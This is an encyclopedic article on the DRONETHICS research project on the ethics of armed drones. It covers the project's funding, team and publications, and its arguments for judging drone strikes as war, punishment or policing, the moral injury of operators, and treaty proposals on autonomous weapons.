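# DRONETHICS: Christian Enemark's European Research Council project on the ethics of armed drones

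## The grant, the team and the plan of research, 2018 to 2023

DRONETHICS was a research project on the ethics of armed drones. Christian Enemark, a professor of international relations, led it at the University of Southampton in England from 2018 to 2023, with funding from the European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's funding body for academic research. Its full title was "Emergent Ethics of Drone Violence: Toward a Comprehensive Governance Framework". Enemark thought that some drone killings were not war, although writers on drones commonly called their subject "drone warfare" and asked whether the warfare was just. He therefore used the project to ask what kinds of violence drones make possible and which moral rules fit each kind.

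### Armed drones and the rules for killing

In *Moralities of Drone Violence*, the project's main book, Enemark (2023) defines an armed drone as a reusable aircraft that has no human operator on board, carries at least one weapon, and has the sensors and communications to direct that weapon. The definition excludes missiles and "kamikaze" drones, which crash into their targets. The best-known armed drones are the American Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper. A crew in the United States can use a satellite link to watch a person in another part of the world on video and then kill that person with a missile.

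The US government began using armed drones in late 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, and later used them in Iraq, Syria, Libya, Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen. For about fourteen years only the United States, Britain and Israel had them. Pakistan carried out its first strike in 2015, and Nigeria, Iran and Turkey followed within about a year.

Much of the moral argument has been about American strikes. The drone operators were often in no physical danger, and critics feared that a government that risks none of its own people will use force too readily. Some of the people killed were far from any fighting, which made it hard to say what war they had died in. The United States also made terrible mistakes. In August 2021, as the war in Afghanistan was ending, a US drone killed a misidentified aid worker in Kabul and nine members of his family.

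Such killings are usually judged by the Just War principles, which have developed over many centuries and now underlie much of the international law on armed conflict. Some of them apply to the decision to go to war. A state needs proper authority and a just cause, meaning its own defence or the defence of others. The damage it expects to do must be proportionate to the wrong it wants to remedy. It must have a reasonable prospect of success, and war must be a last resort. Two more principles apply once fighting has begun. Discrimination requires soldiers to aim at combatants and not at civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military benefit. A strike that kills bystanders can pass both tests, so civilian deaths alone do not settle whether it was wrong.

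Peacetime morality is much stricter, and the law reflects the difference. Under the law of armed conflict (international humanitarian law), soldiers may kill enemy combatants because of their status, whatever they are doing at the time. They may also kill civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting. Human rights law, which governs policing, starts from everyone's right to life. An officer must respond to a person's conduct and may kill only in rare circumstances. The same missile strike on the same man could therefore be lawful in a war and violate his right to life outside one. Enemark points out that this gives governments a motive to call their violence war.

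Some philosophers deny that there are two moralities here. Jeff McMahan holds that killing in war has the same justifications as killing anywhere else, and that they depend on who is in the right. Enemark grants that this works well for a robber and a pedestrian, but replies that in war each side insists it is in the right, and usually nobody can settle the question while the killing is going on. This practical reply doesn't refute McMahan, who could accept it and still maintain that there is a single deeper morality.

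Enemark had been publishing on drones since 2011. In his 2014 book, *Armed Drones and the Ethics of War*, he linked the appeal of these weapons to a "post-heroic" reluctance to lose a country's own personnel. He questioned whether killing from complete safety could fit a traditional idea of military virtue in which physical courage is central.

### The grant and the plan

The project was funded by an ERC Consolidator Grant, no. 771082. The scheme is for researchers of any nationality who finished their doctorates seven to twelve years earlier and work at an institution in the EU or an associated country. It pays up to €2 million over up to five years, most of it for team salaries. The University of Southampton announced the award on 3 January 2018 in *Research into the ethics of drone violence receives major EU funding boost* (2018). Enemark's grant was €1,359,348, below the average of about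 €1.9 million for the round, which awarded 329 grants worth €630 million in total.

The university announced a four-year project. The data sheet in Opendata, web and dolomites' *Emergent Ethics of Drone Violence*, a copy of the EU's open data on research, gives its dates as 1 July 2018 to 30 June 2022. The work took a year longer. The final reporting period ran to 30 June 2023, according to CORDIS's *Emergent Ethics of Drone Violence*, the project's entry in the European Commission's public database of the research it funds.

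In that final report the team set out three questions: what drone violence is, why people can morally justify or condemn it, and how to prevent, restrict or permit it. Each question had an objective. The first, theory, was to develop a full account of drone violence on which moral thinking could build. The second, judgment, was to find out how officials, academics, drone operators and AI engineers argue for or against drone violence, and to assess those arguments. The third, governance, was to produce recommendations for policymakers.

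They divided the work into seven packages. One was for the general theory, and four took up different ways of understanding a drone killing:

- as war;
- as violent law enforcement, which covers both policing and punishment;
- as "tele-intimate" violence, in which an operator kills from far away but sees the victim closely on video;
- as "devolved" violence, in which artificial intelligence (AI) takes over functions of the weapon system that humans used to perform.

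The other two packages covered workshops and interviews, and administration and publicity. The four-way division survives in the chapters of *Moralities of Drone Violence*.

The plan's four categories describe different aspects of drone violence, so they can overlap. War and law enforcement describe what a state is doing when it kills, tele-intimacy describes the experience of the person at the controls, and devolution concerns who or what performs the weapon's functions. A single strike could easily be warfare, tele-intimate and partly devolved at once, and it may then have to meet several standards.

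### The team

Two postdoctoral researchers joined Enemark, one in December 2018 and the other in February 2019. They appear in the final report only as numbers, but their publications show that Lindsay Clark led the work on tele-intimate violence and Thompson Chengeta the work on devolved violence. The researcher in charge of devolved violence had submitted a paper for a volume of conference proceedings, and the only such paper in the project's own list, the University of Southampton's *Publications*, is Chengeta's, on whether existing law can govern autonomous weapons.

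Clark took her doctorate at the University of Birmingham and then worked in Canberra on another project about new technologies and the ethics of war, according to the University of Sussex, where she became a lecturer in 2022. She specialises in gender and military technology and published a book on gender and drone warfare in 2019. Chengeta is a lawyer with degrees from Midlands State University, Pretoria and Harvard. While at Southampton he also gave legal advice to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and to several African states, according to the Forum on the Arms Trade's *Thompson Chengeta*, so he was taking part in the diplomatic debate over autonomous weapons as well as studying it.

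Enemark himself led the work on general theory, war, law enforcement and administration. All three team members contributed to the package for workshops and interviews, but the final report lists no leader for it.

### The Southampton workshop and its book

On 16 and 17 July 2019 the project held a workshop in Southampton called "Governing Drone Violence: Concepts, Moralities and Rules". Fourteen people took part, from Australia, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States. Nine of the papers were revised and became the chapters of *Ethics of drone strikes* (2021), which Enemark edited.

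The contributors disagreed most clearly over whether Just War thinking can cope with drones. Christian Nikolaus Braun thought it could, if philosophers reworked its requirements of sovereign authority, just cause and right intention with targeted killing in mind. Max Brookman-Byrne argued that the American campaigns in Yemen and Somalia were policing operations, that the stricter rules of human rights law should govern them, and that they resembled the "air control" programmes of the colonial era. Enemark's own chapter, on drone strikes as punishment, was closer to Brookman-Byrne's. He recommended treating a strike as something other than war when it is uncertain whether it belongs to war, to leave less room for arbitrary killing.

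Another dispute was whether people who kill in war must themselves face danger. In essays from 1999 and 2002 about air power in general, the legal scholar Paul Kahn had argued that war requires both sides to run some risk, so "riskless warfare" is a paradox. Robert Sparrow returned to these essays in his chapter and judged their central argument mistaken but still worth considering. Peter Olsthoorn asked which traditional military virtues a drone operator needs, and found that courage and loyalty are no longer central. His claim differs from Kahn's, because a job may require little courage and still be part of a war.

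Christopher Fuller wrote about Britain, whose government has adopted a legal position on self-defence and imminent threats to support its strikes abroad, even though a prime minister has weaker domestic legal authority for them than an American president. Clark and Enemark applied a feminist ethics of care to drone operators and to people living under drones. The last two chapters were about AI. Peter Lee called for binding principles on the growing autonomy of military drones, while Chengeta thought states were very unlikely to agree on regulation in the United Nations forum where they were discussing it.

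Chantal Lavallée (2021), in *Book review*, found the volume's analyses "rich, innovative and complementary". Lavallée, who teaches at the Royal Military College Saint-Jean in Canada, went through the book chapter by chapter and raised no objections, so her praise is not much of a test of the arguments. Her summaries make one limitation fairly plain: the contributors looked most closely at American and British strikes, although Turkey, Iran, Nigeria and others had been using armed drones for several years.

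In the closing chapter, *Conclusion*, Enemark (2021) picked out three concerns he expected to last: what it means for the person using violence to be at risk, how to categorise the violence, and how to govern it better. He did not try to reconcile his contributors' views.

### What the team produced, and how the project changed

According to CORDIS, by June 2023 the three researchers had submitted to publishers eleven articles, eight chapters, a conference paper, two authored books, the edited volume and two policy papers. Enemark wrote five of the articles, Chengeta four and Clark two. The three had also presented their work at 20 conferences, 14 workshops and 51 other events.

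These are counts of submitted manuscripts, not all of which had been published. The list of publications in CORDIS's *Emergent Ethics of Drone Violence* has 22 entries, and the only authored book among them is Enemark's. The other book manuscript, Chengeta's, is on neither that list nor the university's.

By the time the project ended in 2023, its definition of drone violence was narrower than the one the ERC had agreed to fund. The proposal, which CORDIS also holds, defined it as any "violence involving a weapon system that is radically remote from its immediate user". Read literally, that includes long-range missiles and armed robots on land or at sea. In the final report, the weapon system also had to be "aerial" and "reusable". The narrower scope gave the researchers a more coherent subject, and Enemark defends it for that reason. It also excluded one-way attack drones, although the person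 who launches one may be just as remote from the victim.

In the proposal, remoteness could come about through a transfer of "agency" from humans to machines, but the final report described this as a transfer of "functional control" to AI. The change was substantive, because the term "agency" suggests that a machine might act, and perhaps answer for its acts, whereas Enemark came to reject the idea that an AI system could be a moral agent at all.

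The project also renamed one of the four kinds of violence, from "interpersonal violence" in the proposal to "tele-intimate violence" in the final report. The new term is more precise, since a stabbing is also interpersonal. It captures the drone operator's distinctive combination of great distance and a close view. The renaming seems to have come before the narrower definition, because an undated page on the project's website, the University of Southampton's *About the project*, uses "tele-intimate" alongside the old, broad wording about weapon systems.

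Enemark had proposed a team drawing on international relations, moral philosophy and computer science. The final report omits computer science and adds international law and gender studies. This change probably reflects the hiring of Chengeta, a lawyer, and Clark, who worked on gender. As a result, a lawyer led the research on AI in weapons, in a team with no computer scientist.

The team also promised in its proposal to "engage closely with officials, drone operators, and roboticists", but there is little record of it doing so. According to the final report on CORDIS, a university ethics committee approved interviews, in person or online, an outside adviser was available, and all three researchers recruited participants for their own packages. The report does not give the number of interviews or any findings from them, and none of the 22 titles on the list of publications indicates an interview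 study. The University of Southampton claims in *Emergent Ethics of Drone Violence* that the team "proactively engaged" with people in government, the military profession and non-government organisations, but it names none of them. This lack of detail matters a good deal for the objective called judgment, because the team had undertaken to find out how operators and engineers themselves reason about drone killing. The final report describes only one later meeting with outsiders, a workshop on a code of ethics in London in March 2022, and the participants it mentions came from non-government organisations.

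## Judging drone strikes as war, punishment or policing, 2019 to 2023

In *Moralities of Drone Violence*, Enemark first decides what kind of violence a killing is and then judges it by the morality of that kind. He insists on this order because people often judge a killing first and then choose a word that suits their verdict. Calling a killing an assassination already condemns it, since nobody speaks of a good assassination. "War" is a more favourable word, because some wars are just. Critics sometimes withhold it in protest, as the historian Avi Shlaim did when he described Israel's 2008 offensive in Gaza as a one-sided massacre and "not a war". Enemark would first settle whether it was a war and, if it was, then ask whether it was unjust.

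Edinburgh University Press published the book in February 2023 and made the electronic edition free. Much of the book drew on earlier work. Enemark developed the argument about punishment from his chapter in *Ethics of drone strikes*, the volume that came out of the 2019 workshop, and the pages on police drones from a 2021 article in *Criminal Justice Ethics*. The chapter on grey drone violence, which is hard to classify as either war or law enforcement, reproduces a 2021 article from the *European Journal of International Security*. He credits no earlier version of the chapter on war.

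The *Journal of Military Ethics* published a five-page review, *Moralities of Drone Violence by Christian Enemark* (2024). On the publisher's page for Enemark's book, the philosopher Seumas Miller calls its analyses "comprehensive, empirically informed and distinctive". Publishers print endorsements to sell books, so this is weak evidence of quality, though Miller does disagree with Enemark on a basic point. Like some other philosophers, Miller thinks soldiers fighting for an unjust cause cannot fight justly, whereas Enemark holds both sides to the same rules of conduct.

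### The killing of Qasem Soleimani

On 3 January 2020 an American Reaper drone fired two missiles at a vehicle near Baghdad airport, killing the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani, four other Iranian officers and five members of Iraq's Popular Mobilisation Forces. No state had previously used an armed drone to kill a senior official of another state in a third country.

The US government gave several explanations for the strike. The Defense Department called it defensive and accused Soleimani of planning attacks on Americans, but also held him responsible for hundreds of past deaths. President Donald Trump said he had acted to save American lives and "deliver American justice". His secretary of state insisted that the threat was imminent, while his defense secretary admitted he had seen no specific evidence of a threat to American embassies. The attorney general called imminence "something of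 a red herring", and Trump tweeted that it didn't matter because of Soleimani's "horrible past".

Enemark opens the book with this case but does not classify it. The standards in his later chapters lead to quite different questions about it. If the strike was an act of war, Soleimani was a combatant, and the Americans could kill him because of his position, whatever he was doing that night. They would still have needed a just cause for resorting to war and no better way to pursue that cause. The nine others were officers and militiamen, so they would probably have been legitimate targets too.

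If the strike on Soleimani was policing, his rank did not make it permissible to kill him. The missiles had to be the only way to stop an immediate threat to life, so the defense secretary's admission seriously weakens the case for the strike. The nine other deaths are also much harder to excuse, because police may not endanger bystanders in the way soldiers may. If the strike was punishment, the attorney general was right that imminence was irrelevant, but a court should have convicted Soleimani first, and no court had.

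Agnès Callamard, then the United Nations (UN) special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, examined the strike in a report later that year. Neither government had seemed to think the two countries were at war, so she applied human rights law and found that the United States had arbitrarily violated Soleimani's right to life. Even so, she acknowledged that some drone strikes, including this one, raise "genuine uncertainty" about the basis for justifying them.

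Jeff McMahan, who holds that one morality governs all killing, would presumably think this sorting unnecessary. He would ask whether Soleimani had made himself liable to attack by wrongly threatening others. Enemark replies that in war nobody can settle in time who is in the right. He adds the philosopher Michael Walzer's argument that war is "a coercively collectivizing enterprise", so nobody can attend to each person's moral standing. Walzer's argument is persuasive about two armies, but much less so about a strike on a named man, whose conduct officials may have studied for months before killing him.

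### Risk and the temptation of easy war

Enemark takes his idea of war from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who compared it to a match between two wrestlers, each trying to make the other submit. On this view, entirely one-sided violence is not war because it is not a contest. Paul Kahn's paradox of riskless warfare rests on a similar idea, but Enemark thinks that requiring opposing warriors to threaten each other directly is too strict, since it would exclude much of modern fighting. He requires only that people on both sides face some physical risk during the violence. The crew of a high-flying bomber meet this condition because they might crash, and submariners who launch missiles meet it because they might drown.

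Operators of small drones near a front line are in danger too, so the difficult case is the operator who kills from another continent. Defenders of drones point out that ground crews at foreign airbases and the spies who find the targets may be at risk, but Enemark replies that these people don't do the killing. He counts a distant operator's strike as warfare if it involves vicarious risk. For this, friendly troops or local civilians must be in immediate danger on the ground, the operator must be able to sympathise with them from afar, and the strike must relieve that danger. A missile fired to save a patrol under attack therefore qualifies, but a strike on a target who is far from any fighting and threatens nobody at the time does not.

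This test has some odd results. A pilot who bombs an undefended village risks crashing, although nobody in the village is contesting anything. In a war between two states, a bomber crew that destroyed a headquarters far behind the front would be waging war, but a distant drone operator who destroyed the same building might not be. Enemark's conditions for the operator depend less on risk than on whether the strike protects someone in danger now. Protecting someone is a good reason to permit a killing, but it doesn't obviously make the killing an act of war. Enemark seems to have let a moral consideration into the step he wanted to keep free of them.

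Even when a strike counts as war, many critics complain that drones make war too easy. Enemark doesn't think ease is wrong in itself, since a government might need to act quickly to stop a massacre. He finds that drones could help or hinder a government in meeting most of the Just War principles for resorting to war. In 2011, for example, President Barack Obama sent armed drones to Libya to protect civilians from their own government. The UN Security Council had authorised the intervention, but Obama decided he did not need approval from Congress, because no American personnel were on the ground and escalation was unlikely. Enemark objects that Congress lost its chance to consent, on the public's behalf, to the risk that Obama was wrong.

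An episode from 2019 suggests the opposite effect. Iran shot down an American drone, and Trump called off a retaliatory strike that might have killed an estimated 150 people. "We didn't have a man or woman in the drone," he explained. The political scientist Michael Boyle counters that a state may send drones where it would never risk a pilot, and so provoke more of these incidents.

Enemark's concern is clearest when applied to the principle of last resort. Leaders hesitate to start a war when they expect it to bring grief to families at home, and drones remove some of that hesitation. This claim about how governments behave is plausible, but a few conflicting examples can't establish it. One would need to know how often states with drones would have used force without them. Enemark is rightly cautious, concluding only that drone warfare might be, or become, too easy.

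A popular defence of drones has a similar weakness. Obama once said "with great certainty" that they killed civilians at a far lower rate than conventional war. Enemark answers that this comparison is relevant only if the government would otherwise have sent bombers or fired artillery. If it would have done nothing, the civilians the drone killed would have lived.

Enemark accepts that drones can help people fight more carefully. A member of a British crew recalled watching a man dig before sunrise while a soldier on the ground, who took him for a bomb-layer, tried to get permission to strike. After an hour the crew could tell that the man was sowing seeds. Enemark argues that people who can see this much should meet a higher standard than other soldiers. He says they should spare anyone who only raises money or does political work for the enemy, and should take a wider view of harm to civilians.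 If a crew has watched a fighter go home to his children, it knows that a strike will take away a parent, so the strike should require a greater military benefit. A crew that watched less closely would have less harm to weigh, so the standard would also need to include a duty to look.

### Executions without a court

In January 2019 a US drone killed Jamal al-Badawi as he drove alone in Yemen. American prosecutors had charged him over the bombing that killed seventeen sailors on the warship USS *Cole* in 2000, and the State Department had offered up to $5 million for information leading to his arrest. Trump said the military had "delivered justice". Enemark argues that such "personality strikes", which target named people, can amount to punishment when they take place outside war zones. The United States was not then a party to an armed conflict in Yemen, and apparently no judge had approved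 the killing.

Obama's officials had denied that they were punishing anyone and said they were acting against people who posed a "continuing and imminent threat". Enemark thinks the word "continuing" implies an interest in what the person has already done. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, reportedly compared the government to a battered spouse, who need not wait for the next blow before acting in self-defence. When an interviewer asked Koh how to deliver justice to the enemy, he mentioned trials and then added, "Drones also deliver".

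This evidence is weaker than Enemark suggests. A history of attacks is also a good reason to expect more of them, so officials who dwell on the past may still be thinking about prevention. Trump's boasts are harder to explain that way. So is an article Boris Johnson wrote a year before he became British prime minister, which admitted that killing terrorists in Syria was partly "payback".

The Obama administration's procedure supports the argument better. Every week, more than a hundred security officials met by video to review suspects' biographies and recommend whom to kill next. Participants challenged the evidence, and a committee under the president voted on the targets. Enemark calls the outcome an administrative execution. The deliberations were long and often careful, but one branch of government acted as prosecutor, jury, judge and executioner, and nobody independent tested the case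 against the suspect.

Enemark also calls it "wild justice", a phrase he takes from a study of revenge and law by Katherine Maynard and two colleagues. He connects it to the American frontier and to films in which a hero has to break the law to see justice done. President George W. Bush drew on the same tradition days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when he recalled the old "Wanted, Dead or Alive" posters. Enemark warns against making too much of this, noting that the United States insisted on trials for the Nazi leaders when Britain's foreign secretary favoured summary executions. Still, "wild justice" is a loaded term for a writer who wants to classify violence before judging it.

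In 2013, Obama raised the possibility of involving a court in decisions about drone strikes, which might answer the objection that no court is involved. Some scholars support a "drone court" that would try suspects in their absence. Opponents say that courts are too slow. Enemark disagrees, because a court would only have to decide whether someone may be targeted and could leave the timing to others. US officials spent well over a year discussing whether to kill Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen who died in a drone strike in Yemen in 2011. That gave his father time to ask a judge to stop them, without success.

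Enemark is more worried about fairness. The government would have to announce the trial so that the accused could surrender. An accused who stayed away would need a lawyer and perhaps a secure line to that lawyer. The judge would have to be satisfied throughout that capture was infeasible and not just inconvenient. Few governments could meet these conditions. A court that did not meet them could still pass a death sentence, and the killing would then look more legitimate than it was.

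Even after a fair trial, an explosion that kills a convict can also kill the people near him, and Enemark thinks that this alone could be reason enough to ban punitive strikes. Yet he reports in his chapter on war that the US military has used a version of the Hellfire missile with long blades in place of explosives. If such a weapon reliably spared bystanders, this objection would be much weaker, and the case against court-ordered strikes would rest mainly on the unfairness of the trial.

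### Police officers at a distance

When Enemark was writing, there were no reports of police anywhere using an armed drone violently. A South African company was already selling a drone that could fire pepper balls and plastic balls at crowds, and police in the Indian city of Lucknow reportedly bought five in 2015. North Dakota had passed a law that left police free to arm drones with "non-lethal" weapons. Police had also already killed remotely without a drone. In 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman with a bomb carried by a ground robot.

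The International Association of Chiefs of Police opposes arming drones, mainly because it doubts the public would accept armed drones. Enemark points out that public opinion can change, and prefers to rely on three principles from UN standards on police use of force. Necessity means officers may use force only when nothing milder will work, only as much as they need, and only against an immediate threat. Proportionality means they may not do more harm than the threat warrants, so they may risk killing only to protect life. Precaution means commanders should plan operations so that officers are less likely to need force.

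An officer who operates a drone from somewhere safe does not need to act in self-defence. Police have shot people who reached suddenly for a phone because the officers feared it was a gun, but a remote officer could wait to see what it was. Enemark cites Northern Ireland, where officers used drastically less force once they had long shields and fireproof overalls. The comparison is limited because those officers were still in the street and could talk to people or arrest them.

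Enemark recognises that a drone takes those options away. It can't hold someone's arm or handcuff them, so its mildest force might be an electric shock, a rubber bullet or a chemical spray. The officer also sees the scene only through a camera and may misjudge a suspect's manner. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Graham v. Connor* (1989) that judges must assess police force from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer "on the scene". On a strict reading, an officer who uses a drone from elsewhere could never claim to have acted reasonably.

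Enemark therefore finds that the answer depends on the emergency. Using an armed drone against a lone sniper who is firing on a crowd from a tall building would probably be both necessary and proportionate. With a hostage-taker, it is better to have an officer present who can negotiate and accept a surrender. He is most doubtful about using drones against crowds, because tear gas affects everyone it reaches and people may become angrier when a machine attacks them and they have nobody to confront. The point about anger is a guess, as he more or less acknowledges, but precaution gives police a reason to take it seriously before they use drones this way.

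### Grey violence over Pakistan

Between 2004 and 2017, American drones were constantly overhead for long periods in the Federally Administered Tribal Areas, a region of north-western Pakistan on the Afghan border. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) carried out "signature strikes" there against people whose names it often did not know. It chose them because their behaviour matched a pattern, such as transporting weapons or associating with known militants. The purpose was to keep terrorist groups so busy hiding that they could not organise attacks.

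In 2016 the US government reported 473 counterterrorism strikes "outside areas of active hostilities" over the previous seven years. It estimated that they had killed between 2,372 and 2,581 combatants and between 64 and 116 non-combatants. Enemark doubts the figures, but he is more interested in the categories, because people can be combatants only in a war. He accuses the government of using wartime permission to kill in places where it did not claim to be at war. Koh had argued in 2010 that a state could use lethal force in self-defence without being in an armed conflict. This would create a third kind of legitimate violence, and Enemark objects that the state's right to defend itself would then displace the target's right to life.

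The tribal areas are a less clear case than Yemen because American troops were fighting just across a porous border throughout this period. Some of the strikes may have relieved an immediate danger to those troops, in which case they would count as war under Enemark's test of vicarious risk.

Other scholars had proposed names for this violence, and Enemark rejects three of them. Daniel Brunstetter and others call it *vim*, or "force short of war", and want special rules for it that might even forbid all incidental harm to civilians. Enemark does not object to strict rules, but he argues that they define this force only as smaller than large-scale war, which leaves no way to tell it from a small war. A campaign that seems minor to the state conducting it may also seem very large to the people living under the drones.

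Several writers call the drone campaigns terrorism because whole communities lived in fear of them. Enemark accepts that people were terrified, but he reserves the term "terrorism" for deliberate violence against civilians and sees little evidence of that. He makes a possible exception for "double-tap" strikes, in which a drone fires again at people who have come to help the victims of its first missile.

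Enemark argues against a third label, imperialism. Drone strikes have a clear historical parallel in the 1920s, when Britain's Royal Air Force bombed rebellious districts in Iraq and on the North-West Frontier, which later became part of Pakistan. But he says an empire takes control of a society in order to exploit and govern it. The British ran Iraq's administration and wanted its oil. The United States did not seek resources or the power to govern in Pakistan, Somalia or Yemen, and it used drones partly to avoid occupying them.

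He therefore calls the violence "quasi-imperialistic". The foreign power exerts only a limited form of domination over a population, by threatening it from the air, and accepts none of an occupier's duties, such as keeping order and providing basic services. The violence also has no natural end, because its aim is to contain a risk rather than to defeat anyone.

Enemark's moral objections all arise from this open-endedness. Officials stretched the word "imminent" to allow killing people long before any attack, when there was still time to try something else. The benefits were doubtful, since most of the dead were reportedly low-ranking and some informants may have used the CIA to settle private feuds. Meanwhile, the harm kept accumulating. Although each strike might be aimed only at a suspect, a government that continues for years knows it will keep killing innocent people. It then has a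 duty to keep reducing its mistakes, which it can hardly do without investigating on the ground. He concludes that violence of this kind is morally unacceptable and that states should avoid it.

The objections are strong, but they don't depend much on Enemark's new name for the campaign, because he derives them from the right to life, which he applies to any killing outside war. His contribution is to consider the strikes over time, since anyone who judges them one by one could approve each of them and miss what is wrong with the series.

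The critical theorist Mark Neocleous would reject sorting drone strikes into war, punishment and policing. He holds that "war and police are always already together", since states use both to impose order. Enemark mentions this view in an endnote to his first chapter without arguing against it there. His account of Pakistan comes fairly close to it, because he ends by describing the strikes as the aerial "policing" of terrorist risks. But by this he means managing a population from above rather than protecting a community through officers who answer to it. Neocleous may well be right that states mix war and policing. Enemark can reply that this is a reason to keep the standards for each separate, because a government that could treat them as one thing would have a strong incentive to choose the looser rules.

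## Drone operators and weapons that use AI, 2019 to 2025

Whether a strike is war or punishment can matter greatly to the people who carry it out. Wayne Phelps, a retired US Marine Corps officer, reported in a 2021 book that members of an American military drone unit had refused to kill Anwar al-Awlaki because they thought it illegal to kill a US citizen without a trial. The unit's commander lost his job, and the CIA took over the mission. Enemark retells the story in *Moralities of Drone Violence* to introduce a harm that most writers on drones had missed, which is that operators may injure themselves by killing when they believe it is wrong.

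### What operators see and what it may do to them

Two people, sitting side by side, operate a Reaper. The pilot flies the aircraft and releases the missile, while the sensor operator controls the cameras and holds a laser on the target until the missile hits. Most of the job is watching. Before the planned killing of a suspected terrorist, a crew may watch him for days, weeks or months while it waits for a chance to strike without harming too many other people. American operators have described seeing people drink tea, shop for cigarettes, go to evening prayers, do laundry and have sex. After the strike, the crew keeps watching and may see severed body parts and distraught relatives.

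Tele-intimate violence of this kind doesn't fit the old assumption, set out in Dave Grossman's book *On Killing*, that killing is easier when the victim is farther away. Bomber crews in the Second World War, for example, killed civilians they never saw. Enemark argues that distance made killing easier only because it hid the victims, and that drone crews can see their victims very well. He also disagrees with critics who feared that operators would kill as casually as people playing video games.

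Moral injury is lasting harm to a person who becomes convinced they have done wrong. The idea grew out of research on nurses, who feel "moral distress" when regulations stop them from doing what they think is right. Jonathan Shay brought it into the study of soldiers in the 1990s with a book on Vietnam veterans. Moral injury differs from post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), a medical diagnosis connected with losing one's sense of safety. Rachel MacNair showed in 2002 that guilt and the symptoms of PTSD can each occur without the other. Enemark worries that if doctors treat guilt as an illness, commanders will find it easier to dismiss an operator's objection to a strike as a symptom.

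The camera is the main reason he expects moral injury among drone crews, but he gives two others. Operators at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada can drive home to the suburbs of Las Vegas after a shift, so they keep moving between work, where killing is permitted, and civilian life, where it is forbidden. They are also in no physical danger, and soldiers have traditionally felt that risking their own lives is part of what gives them the right to kill. In 1991 some American pilots disliked attacking Iraqi troops who were retreating from Kuwait, and one compared it to "shooting fish in a barrel", although those pilots, unlike drone operators, could have been hurt in a crash.

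Crews have ways of protecting themselves. One former US airman said that his colleagues called children on the screen "terrorists in training" because they felt they had to dehumanize the children. British operators have thought of themselves as guardians of the troops below. An operator who fires to save a patrol has a clear justification and little time to get to know the target. Enemark therefore expects the risk to be greatest in planned killings far from any fighting, which, for other reasons, he also finds the hardest strikes to justify.

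Nobody knows how common moral injury is among drone crews. Military secrecy keeps most outside researchers away from serving operators, and the few former operators who speak publicly are mostly critical and may not be typical. Doctors have diagnosed PTSD, a different condition, in some American operators, but not at a high rate compared with the US military as a whole. Long shifts and staff shortages also cause distress. In 2020 a medical expert group advising Britain's Ministry of Defence named moral injury as a possible risk and recommended more research. Enemark accepts the limits of the evidence and argues only that drone killing could, in theory, cause moral injury. His account is believable, but interviewing operators, as the project had planned, would have been the obvious way to test it.

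Enemark nevertheless thinks that a government owes some protection to the people it employs to kill. The philosopher Bradley Strawser has argued that a state must use drones instead of crewed aircraft whenever they would do the job equally well, because it should not expose its personnel to unnecessary risk. Enemark replies that this holds only if the state is going to use force anyway, and that an employer who removes the risk of dying should also reduce the moral risk of killing. Operators at Creech reportedly have to contact a psychologist every time they fire a weapon, and some American and British drone units have chaplains. Enemark also wants operators to be able to refuse to carry out strikes. He took up Janina Dill's proposal for conscientious objection "on a strike-by-strike basis", and later included operator refusal in his code of ethics for drone users. Operators have the most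 room to refuse when no friendly troops need immediate help.

A right to refuse helps the operator more than the target. The unit that refused to kill al-Awlaki may have kept a clear conscience, but he was still killed. Enemark also doesn't want to remove the risk of moral injury completely, because an operator who fears guilt has a reason to hold back. The employer would then have to protect its staff from moral injury while leaving enough of the risk to restrain them. Guilt is also a poor guide to whether a strike was wrong, since an operator might feel terrible about a justified killing and nothing about a murder.

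### The ethics of care

In *Drone warriors, revealed humanity, and a feminist ethics of care*, Clark and Enemark (2021) proposed another way for operators to decide whether to kill. They start from the harm done to a child or an elderly parent when a strike kills the person who looks after them. Enemark also argues in his book that crews should weigh this harm. A count of dead and wounded civilians leaves it out, but a crew that has watched a man at home inflicts it knowingly.

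An earlier conference paper, *Drone warriors, shared humanity, and a feminist ethics of care* (2020), connected the proposal to moral injury. Some operators feel guilty even after following every Just War rule, and the paper suggested that they need to reason about people as individuals with their own needs and relationships. According to Lavallée's summary of their chapter, Lindsay Clark and Enemark hoped that this could transform the conduct of war.

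The proposal identifies a real harm, but it is unclear how much weight an operator should give it. A commander with six children may be more dangerous than a recruit who lives alone, and it would be odd if living alone made killing the recruit easier to justify. The people the commander threatens also have families, whom the operator does not see on camera. Care ethics is probably more useful as a reason to hesitate than as a way to choose between targets.

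It also assumes that operators can care about people they see only on video. Robert Sparrow has argued that remote pilots cannot feel genuine compassion for people who appear to them as pixels, and that a team often makes the decision, so an individual may have no chance to show mercy. Rebera and Wood (2025), in *Virtues and Rules in War*, think he exaggerates. They argue that the traditional soldierly virtues still matter for drone pilots, citing the conduct of pilots in Ukraine. Their subject is military virtue in general, but if they are right, an operator could at least do what Clark and Enemark ask.

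Clark's other research was about gender, and it focused more on how people imagine drones than on what an operator should do. Before joining the project, she used the image of a ghost, which is both dead and alive, absent and present, to challenge the either-or categories through which people think about gender in drone warfare (*Grim reapers*, 2018). The University of Southampton also lists her 2022 article *Delivering Life, Delivering Death*, which studies Reaper drones through the themes of hysteria and maternity.

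### The case for a treaty

A government that wanted to spare its operators could give more of their work to AI. Thompson Chengeta, the project's lawyer, studied how this would affect legal responsibility. In a 2021 article, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the inadequacies of existing law*, he argued for a new treaty.

One difficulty for existing law is the "accountability gap" that could arise if a weapon selected its own target and killed civilians. Its designers might have been unable to foresee what it would do, the commander might not have had effective control over it, and nobody can usefully punish a machine. In a 2022 chapter, Chengeta connected these gaps with racial oppression. Enemark notes in his book that critics have widely attacked facial recognition software as inaccurate and discriminatory. If a weapon relied on software that misidentified members of one racial group more often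 than others, that group would suffer more of the mistaken killings, and there might be nobody to hold responsible.

According to Lavallée, Chengeta doubted the UN forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, because its members must reach consensus and powerful states prefer it as a place where they can protect their own interests. States had still not agreed on a treaty by late 2026, more than ten years after the talks began. The convention's expert group was due to report that November to a review conference, which could decide whether to start negotiating one.

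### Whether AI could make moral decisions

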